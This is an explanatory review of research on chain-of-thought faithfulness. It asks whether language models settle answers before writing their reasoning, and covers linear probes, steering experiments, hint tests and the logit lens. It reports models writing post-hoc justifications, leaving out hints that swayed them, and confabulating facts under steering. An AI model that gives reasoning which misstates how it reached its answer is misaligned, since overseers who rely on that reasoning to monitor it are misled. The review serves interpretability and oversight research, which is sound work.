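# Whether language models trained for faithful reasoning still compute their answers before they reason

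## What it means for an answer to be computed before the reasoning

A large language model answers a question by writing text one small piece at a time. When a question takes some thought, many models write out a series of steps before stating an answer. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought, or simply the reasoning. People read it to find out how the model reached its answer, and AI developers hope to use it to catch a model that is going wrong. Both uses assume that the written steps are connected to how the model reached its answer, but sometimes the connection is weak. A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, can already hold an answer before the model writes the first word of reasoning. Some researchers now train models to write reasoning that more accurately reflects how they reach their answers, but it is unclear whether this training changes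 the internal computation or only the text.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested small open models on several kinds of yes-or-no question, and two examples show the difficulty. The first asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism. In the sentence, a man called Ralph talks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The second is a small logic puzzle about a shelf of three books. The blue book is to the right of the orange one, and the orange one is to the right of the black one. Is the black book the leftmost?

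A model thinking step by step about Ralph might write that the battle of Iwo Jima took place in 1945, that Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and that the sentence therefore contains an anachronism. About the shelf it might write that orange is to the right of black, that blue is to the right of orange, and that black is therefore leftmost. Each text has two statements and a "therefore", and nothing in the wording tells a reader which answer needed the steps. The accuracy figures do give a hint. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that Cox and colleagues tested, got 87.4 percent of the anachronism questions right with no reasoning at all and 87.8 percent with it. On the logic puzzles it went from 65.4 percent to 89.6 percent. (These are averages. The model presumably sees the answer to some of the puzzles at once too.)

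### Where an early answer could sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as little more than a code for the token itself, and a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, then updates it one layer at a time. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a further step transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

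Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the last token of the prompt contains only what the model has computed from the prompt. This token is the pre-reasoning position, and in the prompts of Cox and colleagues it is the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:". Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, write $r^{\ell,i}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ after the model has written $i$ tokens of reasoning, so $r^{\ell,0}$ is the state before any reasoning. If $r^{\ell,0}$ holds the answer at some layer, the model computed it without using its written steps.

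A model can do only limited computation before it starts reasoning, because the computation at a single position runs no deeper than the model's stack of layers. Writing gets around this limit by letting the model put an intermediate result into the text and use it at later positions. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied problems designed to require intermediate results, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They found that the models mostly had not computed A when the reasoning began, and computed it while writing.

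When the model writes its answer, attention at that position can draw on the question, the reasoning, and whatever the model computed at the pre-reasoning position. Information can therefore reach the answer directly from the question or through the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) bases its measures on this distinction, partly by blocking attention along one route and seeing how the answer changes. But an early answer can also shape the reasoning text, and the final answer can then follow from that text. Kudo and colleagues explicitly exclude from their study how the model's state before the reasoning affects the reasoning itself. So showing that an answer depends on the written steps doesn't rule out that an answer the model had already reached influenced those steps.

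### Three claims that often run together

"The model already knew the answer" can mean that the answer is decodable early, so that an observer with access to the activations can read it at the pre-reasoning position. This is usually done with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to those activations. Decoding the answer shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) includes this caution about its own probe results.

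A stronger claim is that the model uses the early answer, so that changing it would change the final one. Testing this takes an intervention, for example steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Decodability and use can come apart. When Cox and colleagues turned to a model trained for long reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B, their probe read its answers to the anachronism questions well, yet steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than steering in an unrelated one. (That may mean the model ignores the early answer, or only that this was the wrong way to push on it.)

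Another claim is that the reasoning makes no difference, so the model would have given the same answer with no reasoning or with different reasoning. People tend to infer this from an early answer, but it doesn't follow. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that pointed to the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, the ellipsis changed between 2 and 14 percent of answers, depending on the model, while the misleading version changed between 52 and 78 percent. So the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often followed it when it was misleading. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", which seems right.

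### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled. Cox and colleagues call the settled answer the pre-committed answer. The term is best reserved for an answer that is fixed inside the model before the reasoning and then influences the final answer. Both of the first two claims above must hold for an answer to be pre-committed, and a successful probe alone does not establish that they do.

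Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning can be post-hoc without being unfaithful, and the reverse. A model may spot the iPhone at once and then write down the facts that made it stand out, which would be post-hoc but still a fair account. An answer may also depend on the written reasoning even though the text leaves out some of what drove the answer, or carries information in its choice of words that no human reader would notice. They still think post-hoc reasoning deserves more suspicion, because it has more ways to be unfaithful. Little keeps the text accurate if it makes no difference to the answer.

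*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) uses a looser definition, under which an explanation is faithful if a person who has read it can correctly predict what the model will do on other, related inputs. This definition is easy to test because it depends only on the model's behavior, but a model can therefore meet it without anyone having examined its internal process.

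### The two tests that started the subject

In 2023 nobody had a good way to look inside large models for this purpose, so the early tests worked on text alone. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. They had the model answer with none of the reasoning, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the answer from the shortened text matched the answer from the full text, the missing sentences were probably post-hoc. To get one number per task, they plotted how often the two answers matched against how much of the reasoning was kept, and measured the area above the curve. A score near zero means that shortening the reasoning rarely changed the answer.

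The scores ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks and more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA. A high score did not always mean that reasoning improved accuracy much. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest score, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point.

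Lanham and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning. A separate model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the correct working takes 24 percent of 30 percent and gets 7.2 percent. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. The corruption scores ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as the truncation scores. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter one, which fits the idea that a more capable model more often has the answer beforehand.

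Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test, also in 2023. As Chua and colleagues describe it, the experimenters added a hint favouring one option to the prompt, such as worked examples whose answer was always "(A)" or an answer suggested by the user. The models chose that option more often and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Later versions score how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer.

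The scores vary widely. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Yanda Chen and colleagues scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 25 percent and DeepSeek-R1 at 39 percent in 2025. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and got scores from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Some of the variation in this literature comes from how responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

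### What a better score leaves open

If training raises a model's truncation or corruption score, its answer now depends more on the written reasoning. The model may no longer compute an early answer, or it may still compute one but have learned to follow the text instead. The models Cox and colleagues studied already followed misleading reasoning about anachronisms in this way. They appear to rely heavily on their reasoning when a test corrupts it, but barely when a test removes it. The underlying problem, which Lanham and colleagues acknowledged, is that they had no separate view of the model's internal process to check their scores against.

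There is some evidence that scores of this kind can rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues tested a score that measures how far the answer's probability moves when single steps are removed from a chain of thought. They used a benchmark in which human annotators had labelled individual chains as faithful or unfaithful. A working score would rank a faithful chain above an unfaithful one well over half the time, but this one did so only 35 percent of the time. Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, so its answer barely changes and its faithful reasoning gets a low score. The annotators may have relied partly on whether the answer was correct, which would make the labels less reliable, but the reversal also holds among correct answers alone.

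The hint test has a different gap, because what it scores is a mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint may be incompleteness, the price of squeezing a sprawling computation into a few sentences. To see whether a silent text still does any work, they split the hint's effect in two. Let $x$ be the plain prompt and $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

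$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So reasoning that fails the hint test can still contribute to the model's answer. Conversely, a model can mention a hint that made no difference to its answer.

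From activations at the pre-reasoning position, Mirtaheri and Belkin's nonlinear probes could partly predict whether a hint in the prompt would change the model's answer, which is different from predicting the answer itself. The AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint, so a plain reading of the text would have missed this information.

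Faithfulness training (any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that aims to raise faithfulness by some measure) could therefore have two different effects. One is a reporting change, in which the model computes its answer as before but describes the computation better. For example, a model that used to switch to option B without saying why when a professor favoured it still switches, but now writes that it is relying on the professor. The other is a reasoning change, in which the model reaches its answer differently, say by working through the question and basing its answer on the steps. Training can produce both at once, or one on some questions and the other on others.

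Scores based on text do not reliably separate the two. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same reasoning with and without a hint. Before training, a user's suggestion pulled the model to a wrong answer an extra 23 percent of the time, and this fell to 3 percent after training. The share of hint-following answers that mentioned the suggestion fell from 4 percent to zero. The model's behaviour clearly changed and its reporting did not improve, but nobody looked at the activations, so we don't know what happened at the pre-reasoning position.

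To find out, researchers would have to take the same internal measurements on the same questions before and after training. If training changed only what the model reports, the answer about Ralph's iPhone should be as readable at the colon as before, and tampering with it there should have the same effect on the final answer. If training changed how the model reasons, at least one of these should change. Even then, they might not change for the iPhone question, because the early answer is usually right and the model has little left to work out.

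## Reading the answer with a linear probe before the reasoning starts

At the end of the prompt, a model's residual stream at each layer is a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers don't know in advance which of them, if any, relate to the answer, so they record the activations for many questions and look for a direction that separates the questions the model will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no". If this direction also separates questions that weren't used to find it, the answer was readable before the reasoning began. A linear probe is such a direction together with a rule for scoring new activations against it.

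### From activations to a score

Cox and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each task, half to build the probe and half to test it. Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning, then the question, two options marked (A) and (B), and the line that ends in the colon. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose an option. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon, at every layer, and labelled each recording with the answer the model went on to give, so the probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. They also shuffled which letter meant "yes" and converted the model's chosen letter back to "yes" or "no" before labelling. Otherwise, if the model tended to pick (A), the probe might have predicted only the letter.

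They built the probe by averaging and subtracting. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for training question $i$, and let $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$ be the sets of training questions that the model answered "yes" and "no". Then

$$\mu_{c}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{c}|}\sum_{i \in D_{c}} x_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad w^{(\ell)} = \mu_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$$

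where $c$ is "yes" or "no". The vector $w^{(\ell)}$ points from the average "no" to the average "yes", which is why people call this a difference-of-means probe. The score of a new question $j$ is the cosine of the angle between its activation and this vector:

$$s_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{x_j^{(\ell)} \cdot w^{(\ell)}}{\lVert x_j^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert w^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

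Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. Two training questions that the model answered "yes" have activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), so their mean is (4, 2). Two that it answered "no" have activations (0, 2) and (2, 4), so their mean is (1, 3). Subtracting the "no" mean from the "yes" mean gives $w$ = (3, −1), so a high first number and a low second number indicate "yes". Of four test questions, the model goes on to answer "yes" to the ones at (4, 1) and (2, 3), which score 0.84 and 0.26, and "no" to the ones at (1, 4) and (4, 4), which score −0.08 and 0.45.

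If every "yes" question is paired with every "no" question, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the "yes" question has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs. The exception is the pair where it scores 0.26 and the "no" question scores 0.45, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". An uneven mix of answers doesn't inflate it either. If a model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, a probe that gives every question the same score could be 90 percent accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5.

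Cox and colleagues repeated this at every layer and reported results for the layer with the highest AUC. They chose that layer using the same test questions they used for the reported results, so the published figures are probably a little high.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that can choose to abstain from acting, points out that activations from the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. A probe that agrees with the written reasoning at that point is therefore poor evidence about the model's earlier state. Activations at the colon avoid this problem because the model has not yet written any reasoning. But a probe can still pick up anything in the question that happens to correlate with one answer.

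### Which answers the probes could read

The five models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, all tuned to follow instructions but not trained for long reasoning. Besides the anachronisms and the logic puzzles, the models did two more tasks. In Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an action, such as "keeping things clean", is appropriate. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence like "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The table gives the AUC for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model reasoned before answering.

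| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
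| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

The probes predict answers almost perfectly on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, with an average AUC of 0.996 on both. They do much worse on Logical Deduction, where the average is 0.75, and Cox and colleagues take this to mean that the models work out those answers while writing. In their view, the more a task benefits from reasoning, the less well a probe can predict the answer beforehand. The averages fit this pattern loosely. Reasoning adds about one point of accuracy on Anachronisms, nothing on Social Chemistry, and nearly ten points on Logical Deduction. But it also adds more than nine points on Sports Understanding, where the average AUC is still 0.91.

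Within Logical Deduction, the relationship is even reversed. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and has the most readable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the least readable ones. The likely reason is noise in the smaller model's answers. It gets only 62 percent of these puzzles right with or without reasoning, and the researchers sampled its text with some randomness, so many of its answers may be close to random, and no probe at the colon could predict them. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model computes the answer later, or that it never really computes one.

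On Anachronisms, reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 75.2 to 87.0 percent, yet the probe ranked the model's final answers perfectly before the reasoning began, so it is unclear what the reasoning contributed. The accuracy difference may come from the prompts. For the no-reasoning condition, the researchers also removed the reasoning from the worked examples, which could have lowered the model's accuracy. When they kept the examples intact and replaced only the model's own reasoning with an ellipsis, 6 percent of its correct answers changed.

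The results of that ellipsis test mostly agree with the probe results. The test changed 20 percent of answers or fewer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception is Gemma 2 9B on Sports Understanding, where it changed 52 percent, about as many as guessing would. Yet the probe predicted this model's answers on that task with an AUC of 0.956. So a probe can accurately predict the coming answer from the activations even when the model fails to give that answer without its reasoning.

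### Pushing the answer the other way

To find out whether the models use what the probes read, Cox and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations during writing. If the colon is at position $t_0$, they changed the activation at every later position $t$, in the layer where the probe read best, to

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w \qquad (t > t_0)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward "yes" and a negative $\alpha$ toward "no". The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed toward the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. In the two-number example, the question at (1, 4) scores −0.08 and gets a "no". Adding $w$ once moves it to (4, 3), where it scores 0.57, higher than one of the real "yes" questions.

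A hard enough push in any direction might change answers by disrupting the model, so the researchers also pushed in random directions as a baseline. These directions were at right angles to $w$ and had the same length. In the example, (1, 3) is such a direction, and it moves (1, 4) to (2, 7), which scores −0.04, so the probe's score barely changes. They drew a new random direction for each question and ran this baseline on 50 test questions, including some that the model had got wrong. Wrong answers are probably easier to flip, which if anything makes the baseline harder to beat.

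Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than random steering, the baseline, for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random steering had less effect on them. On the smaller models, random steering flipped a fair number of answers and tended to level off near 50 percent, as you'd expect if the model were guessing. Very strong steering often garbled the output so much that it contained no recognisable answer. Cox and colleagues now say only that steering "often" flips the answer. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, they reported a rate of over 50 percent, which is hard to interpret without the baseline rate.

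They then examined the reasoning that the models wrote before giving a wrong answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from it. In some cases, which the researchers call confabulation, the steered model made up facts that supported the new answer. For example, steering led Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write that "telling on people" is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable, and to call it appropriate. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the reasoning was true but the conclusion did not follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and that papayas cost more, but then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

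Cox and colleagues use both patterns to defend their reading of the results. If steering merely broke the model's ability to reason, it would be surprising to find false statements so well fitted to the new answer. And if steering worked only by changing the written reasoning, a model whose reasoning stayed correct should have kept its correct answer. These are reasonable arguments, but neither pattern was the most common outcome. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 47 were confabulation and 40 were non-entailment, while 108 had false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow either. The researchers call that hallucination, and it became more common as they pushed harder. (The labels are somewhat noisy too. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 200 again, it gave the same label to 81.5 percent.)

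The researchers also raise a simpler explanation for the non-entailment cases. They added the direction at every token, including those in which the model states its answer, so steering may have tipped the final choice between "yes" and "no" without changing any earlier belief. Ruling this out would require stopping the steering before the model begins its final-answer phrase, which they leave to future work. They also never changed the activation at the colon itself, only those after it. Their experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can move the answer when added throughout the writing. They say they are agnostic about whether the value at the colon matters for the answer.

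The direction seems to represent something closer to a general concept than to the specific answer (B). When the researchers used each model's output layer to convert the Anachronisms direction into words, "impossible" was among the top five for three of the five models. On Social Chemistry, they got words such as "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". Many of the other top words were gibberish, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

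### The reasoning model that would not flip

Cox and colleagues could read the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the anachronism task, but steering hardly changed them. Steering also had little effect on the other three tasks, where the AUC was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that when models are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, the written reasoning mostly determines their answers, because the training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers and so makes the final answer depend on it more.

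That may be right, but the steering method could also be at fault. GPT-OSS 20B has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought it would need a different technique. More generally, *ChainSearch* (2026), which tests directions for correctness on an artificial search task, points out that a direction found by a linear classifier may not be the best one to steer with.

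Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and flipped many of the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or respond without one. The main benchmark, When2Call, has more than 3,600 requests, each with a list of available tools, which may be empty. For a second benchmark, they combined requests that a listed tool could handle with requests that none could. They used logistic regression instead of a difference of means, fitting the weights $w$ to bring $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ close to 1 when the model went on to call a tool and close to 0 when it did not.

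Before any reasoning, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. GPT-OSS 20B's tool decisions were also highly predictable at this point, so a probe can read at least some of its answers early. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched that of a probe at the end of it more than 80 percent of the time. This agreement is high, but the reasoning could still change the decision in some cases. Tool calls are also easy to predict. If the list of tools is empty, the prompt nearly determines the decision, and a probe could do well just by detecting the empty list.

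To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues went back to subtracting class means. They added the resulting vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so unlike Cox and colleagues, they changed the pre-reasoning position as well as everything after it. They tested 100 requests for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. At the strongest settings, pushing toward a tool call flipped 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call and 53 percent on the other benchmark. For GLM-Z1-9B, the figures were 21 and 79 percent. Pushing away from a tool call flipped between 11 and 58 percent. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, a much clearer contrast than the random directions gave in the smaller models.

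Steering Qwen3-4B toward a tool call flipped 62 percent of its decisions on When2Call with reasoning on, but only 29 percent with reasoning off. If the early decision simply bypassed the reasoning, one would expect the two rates to be similar. Much of the effect seems to build up through the reasoning text, though a model that reasons also writes more tokens, and the steering is applied again at each one.

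After steering, the reasoning text often justified the new decision. In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play songs. With steering, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how the steered responses differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the 62 flips toward a tool call on When2Call, and attributed 53 of these to invented facts, invented default values or intentions the user had never expressed. When steered away from tools, Qwen3-4B still called the tool in 55 of 100 cases, but its reasoning in those cases was on average more than twice as long as without steering.

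### Where in the prompt a decision appears

Early decisions also appear when a reasoning model has to accept or refuse a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on four such models to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. They used the activation at the first token of the reasoning, one step later than the colon, and got AUCs between 0.84 and 0.95. To check whether the first word itself revealed the outcome, they trained another probe on that word alone, which did little better than chance. GPT-OSS 20B was again among the models. Its AUC was 0.94 on harmful and harmless requests combined, although some of that could come from the probe telling the two kinds of request apart.

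Ri and colleagues also ran probes at 20 points along the prompt. The coming decision was hard to read for most of the prompt and became much easier to read near the end. This suggests that the models combine the relevant information at about the point where researchers usually place the probe, which makes sense for a request whose meaning depends on the whole text. An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are clear enough to settle at once. With reasoning switched off, the usual outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

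In multiple-choice questions, the model seems to do some of the work earlier, as it processes each option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that activations at the line break after an option often contain a strong linear signal about whether that option is correct. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found a correctness direction in three model families, located in the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. When the researchers steered with this direction, the models made up reasoning to support whichever option the steering favoured. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics, which fits the weak probe results on Logical Deduction.

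Unlike a probe at the colon, this design reads one verdict per option, at a point where the model may not have seen the remaining options. A signal of this kind can't be the whole mechanism, as the essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues. Suppose a question asks which of the listed hands would win at rock, paper, scissors, and the first option is rock. Whether rock is correct depends on the options that follow, which the model can't see yet. It has to compare the options later, and the end of the prompt is the last place it can do this before the reasoning starts.

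### Reading the pull of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin also used multiple-choice questions, but their probes predicted whether a hint would change the answer. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions. They recorded the model's answer to each question without a hint, then repeated the question with a hint for each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt giving the "correct choice", or an earlier reply that the researchers had written into the model's side of the conversation. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its own answer, and "aligned" if it had already chosen the hinted option without the hint.

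Their main probe was a Recursive Feature Machine, which is not linear. It predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar training activations, and measures similarity by

$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

Here $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction in the activations counts. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds of fitting, and after each round the method gave more weight to the directions that most affected the predictions. On activations from before the reasoning, this method usually outperformed a linear probe. A weak linear probe may therefore miss information that the activations contain in a form it can't easily read.

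Even so, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.82 at best, far below what Cox and colleagues got for simple judgments. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which could read the whole chain of thought. Probes can detect much more easily which option the hint favours. With the expert hint on a general-knowledge benchmark, a probe recovered the hinted option from Qwen's activations at the start of the reasoning with 99 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 percent. But that information is in the prompt, so recovering it is weak evidence of what the model will do with it.

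The probe could also predict successfully when the model hasn't settled on an answer. A model that is unsure about a question is presumably easier to sway, so the probe may be detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't use anything they found to steer the model, and leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features cause the model to follow the hint.

### Forecasts without the reasoning

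A yes-or-no probe doesn't work when the answer could be any name or place. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues faced this problem with questions about future events in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). They studied models that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting, and gave them news articles with each question. To see what the 32-billion-parameter model would answer before reasoning, they prefilled its response with an empty reasoning block and opened the answer field, so it had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

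The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of the test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent in two sets of questions from a different news source. These rates are high for open-ended questions, where two answers rarely match by luck. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with or without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. A single pass through the model, without sampling any answers, gave almost exactly the same spread of candidates as sampling the immediate answer repeatedly.

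Forced answering tests behaviour, so it is closer to the early truncation tests than to a probe. Sarfati and colleagues did use probes on the activations of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, but these predicted whether its forecast would turn out to be correct, not what the forecast was. Probes applied at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of about 0.76. A probe applied late in the reasoning did no better, so the reasoning hardly made the model's mistakes easier to detect.

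The articles in the prompt probably explain part of the early answers, because a model can often pick out an answer mentioned in an article without much reasoning. The smaller model got 86 to 94 percent of questions right when the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26 to 33 percent when they didn't.

Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions. On two-thirds of them, it made the model more certain of its leading candidate. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4 percent of the time, and 72 percent of the time the model settled on the same wrong answer. Usually the right answer wasn't among the early candidates, so the model may have lacked the knowledge. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. But they compared two separate ways of running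 the model and did not alter the early answer to see whether the answer after reasoning changed too. The model could also be reaching the same answer twice, once directly from the articles and once by reasoning about them.

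## Following the answer through the reasoning with the logit lens and attention probes

A reading at the end of the prompt can't show whether the model then keeps its answer throughout, drops it and returns to it, or replaces it with one it works out while writing. Researchers therefore take readings at many points along the chain of thought. In some studies the answer is readable long before the model states it, and in others only in the last step or two. Differences in the questions, models and reading methods explain much of this disagreement, but not all of it.

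### Decoding a middle layer

To get next-token probabilities from its last layer, a model rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to an earlier layer. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $W_U$ is the output matrix, then

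$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The multiplication gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so they add up to 1. These values are the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training.

Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers, and that the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "the", whose rows in the output matrix are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. At layer 10 the activation is (2, 2). Normalising divides it by the root mean square of its entries, which is 2, and gives (1, 1). All three words score 2, so each has a probability of one third. At layer 20 the activation is (1, 7), which has a root mean square of 5 and normalises to (0.2, 1.4). Now "yes" scores 2.8, "the"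 1.6 and "no" 0.4, and their probabilities are 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07. Somewhere between the two layers, "yes" became the most probable word.

The lens assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer, which may be false. If layer 20 stored the two numbers in the opposite order, (7, 1) would mean "yes", but the logit lens would give "no" a probability of 0.72. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a matrix and an offset learned for each layer, fitted so that the decoded probabilities come close to the model's final ones. In the example, it would swap the two numbers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$ before normalising. $J_\ell$ is the average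 effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer. The plain logit lens is the case where $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses the model itself as the decoder. The researcher copies an activation from one run and inserts it into a run on another prompt, such as a list in which every word appears twice. How the model continues the list indicates what the activation represented. Because the later layers still process the activation, this can reveal information that the output matrix can't decode directly. But those layers may also compute part of the answer, so the activation may have contained only information that made the answer easy to compute, not the answer itself.

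### Why one probe has to look at many positions

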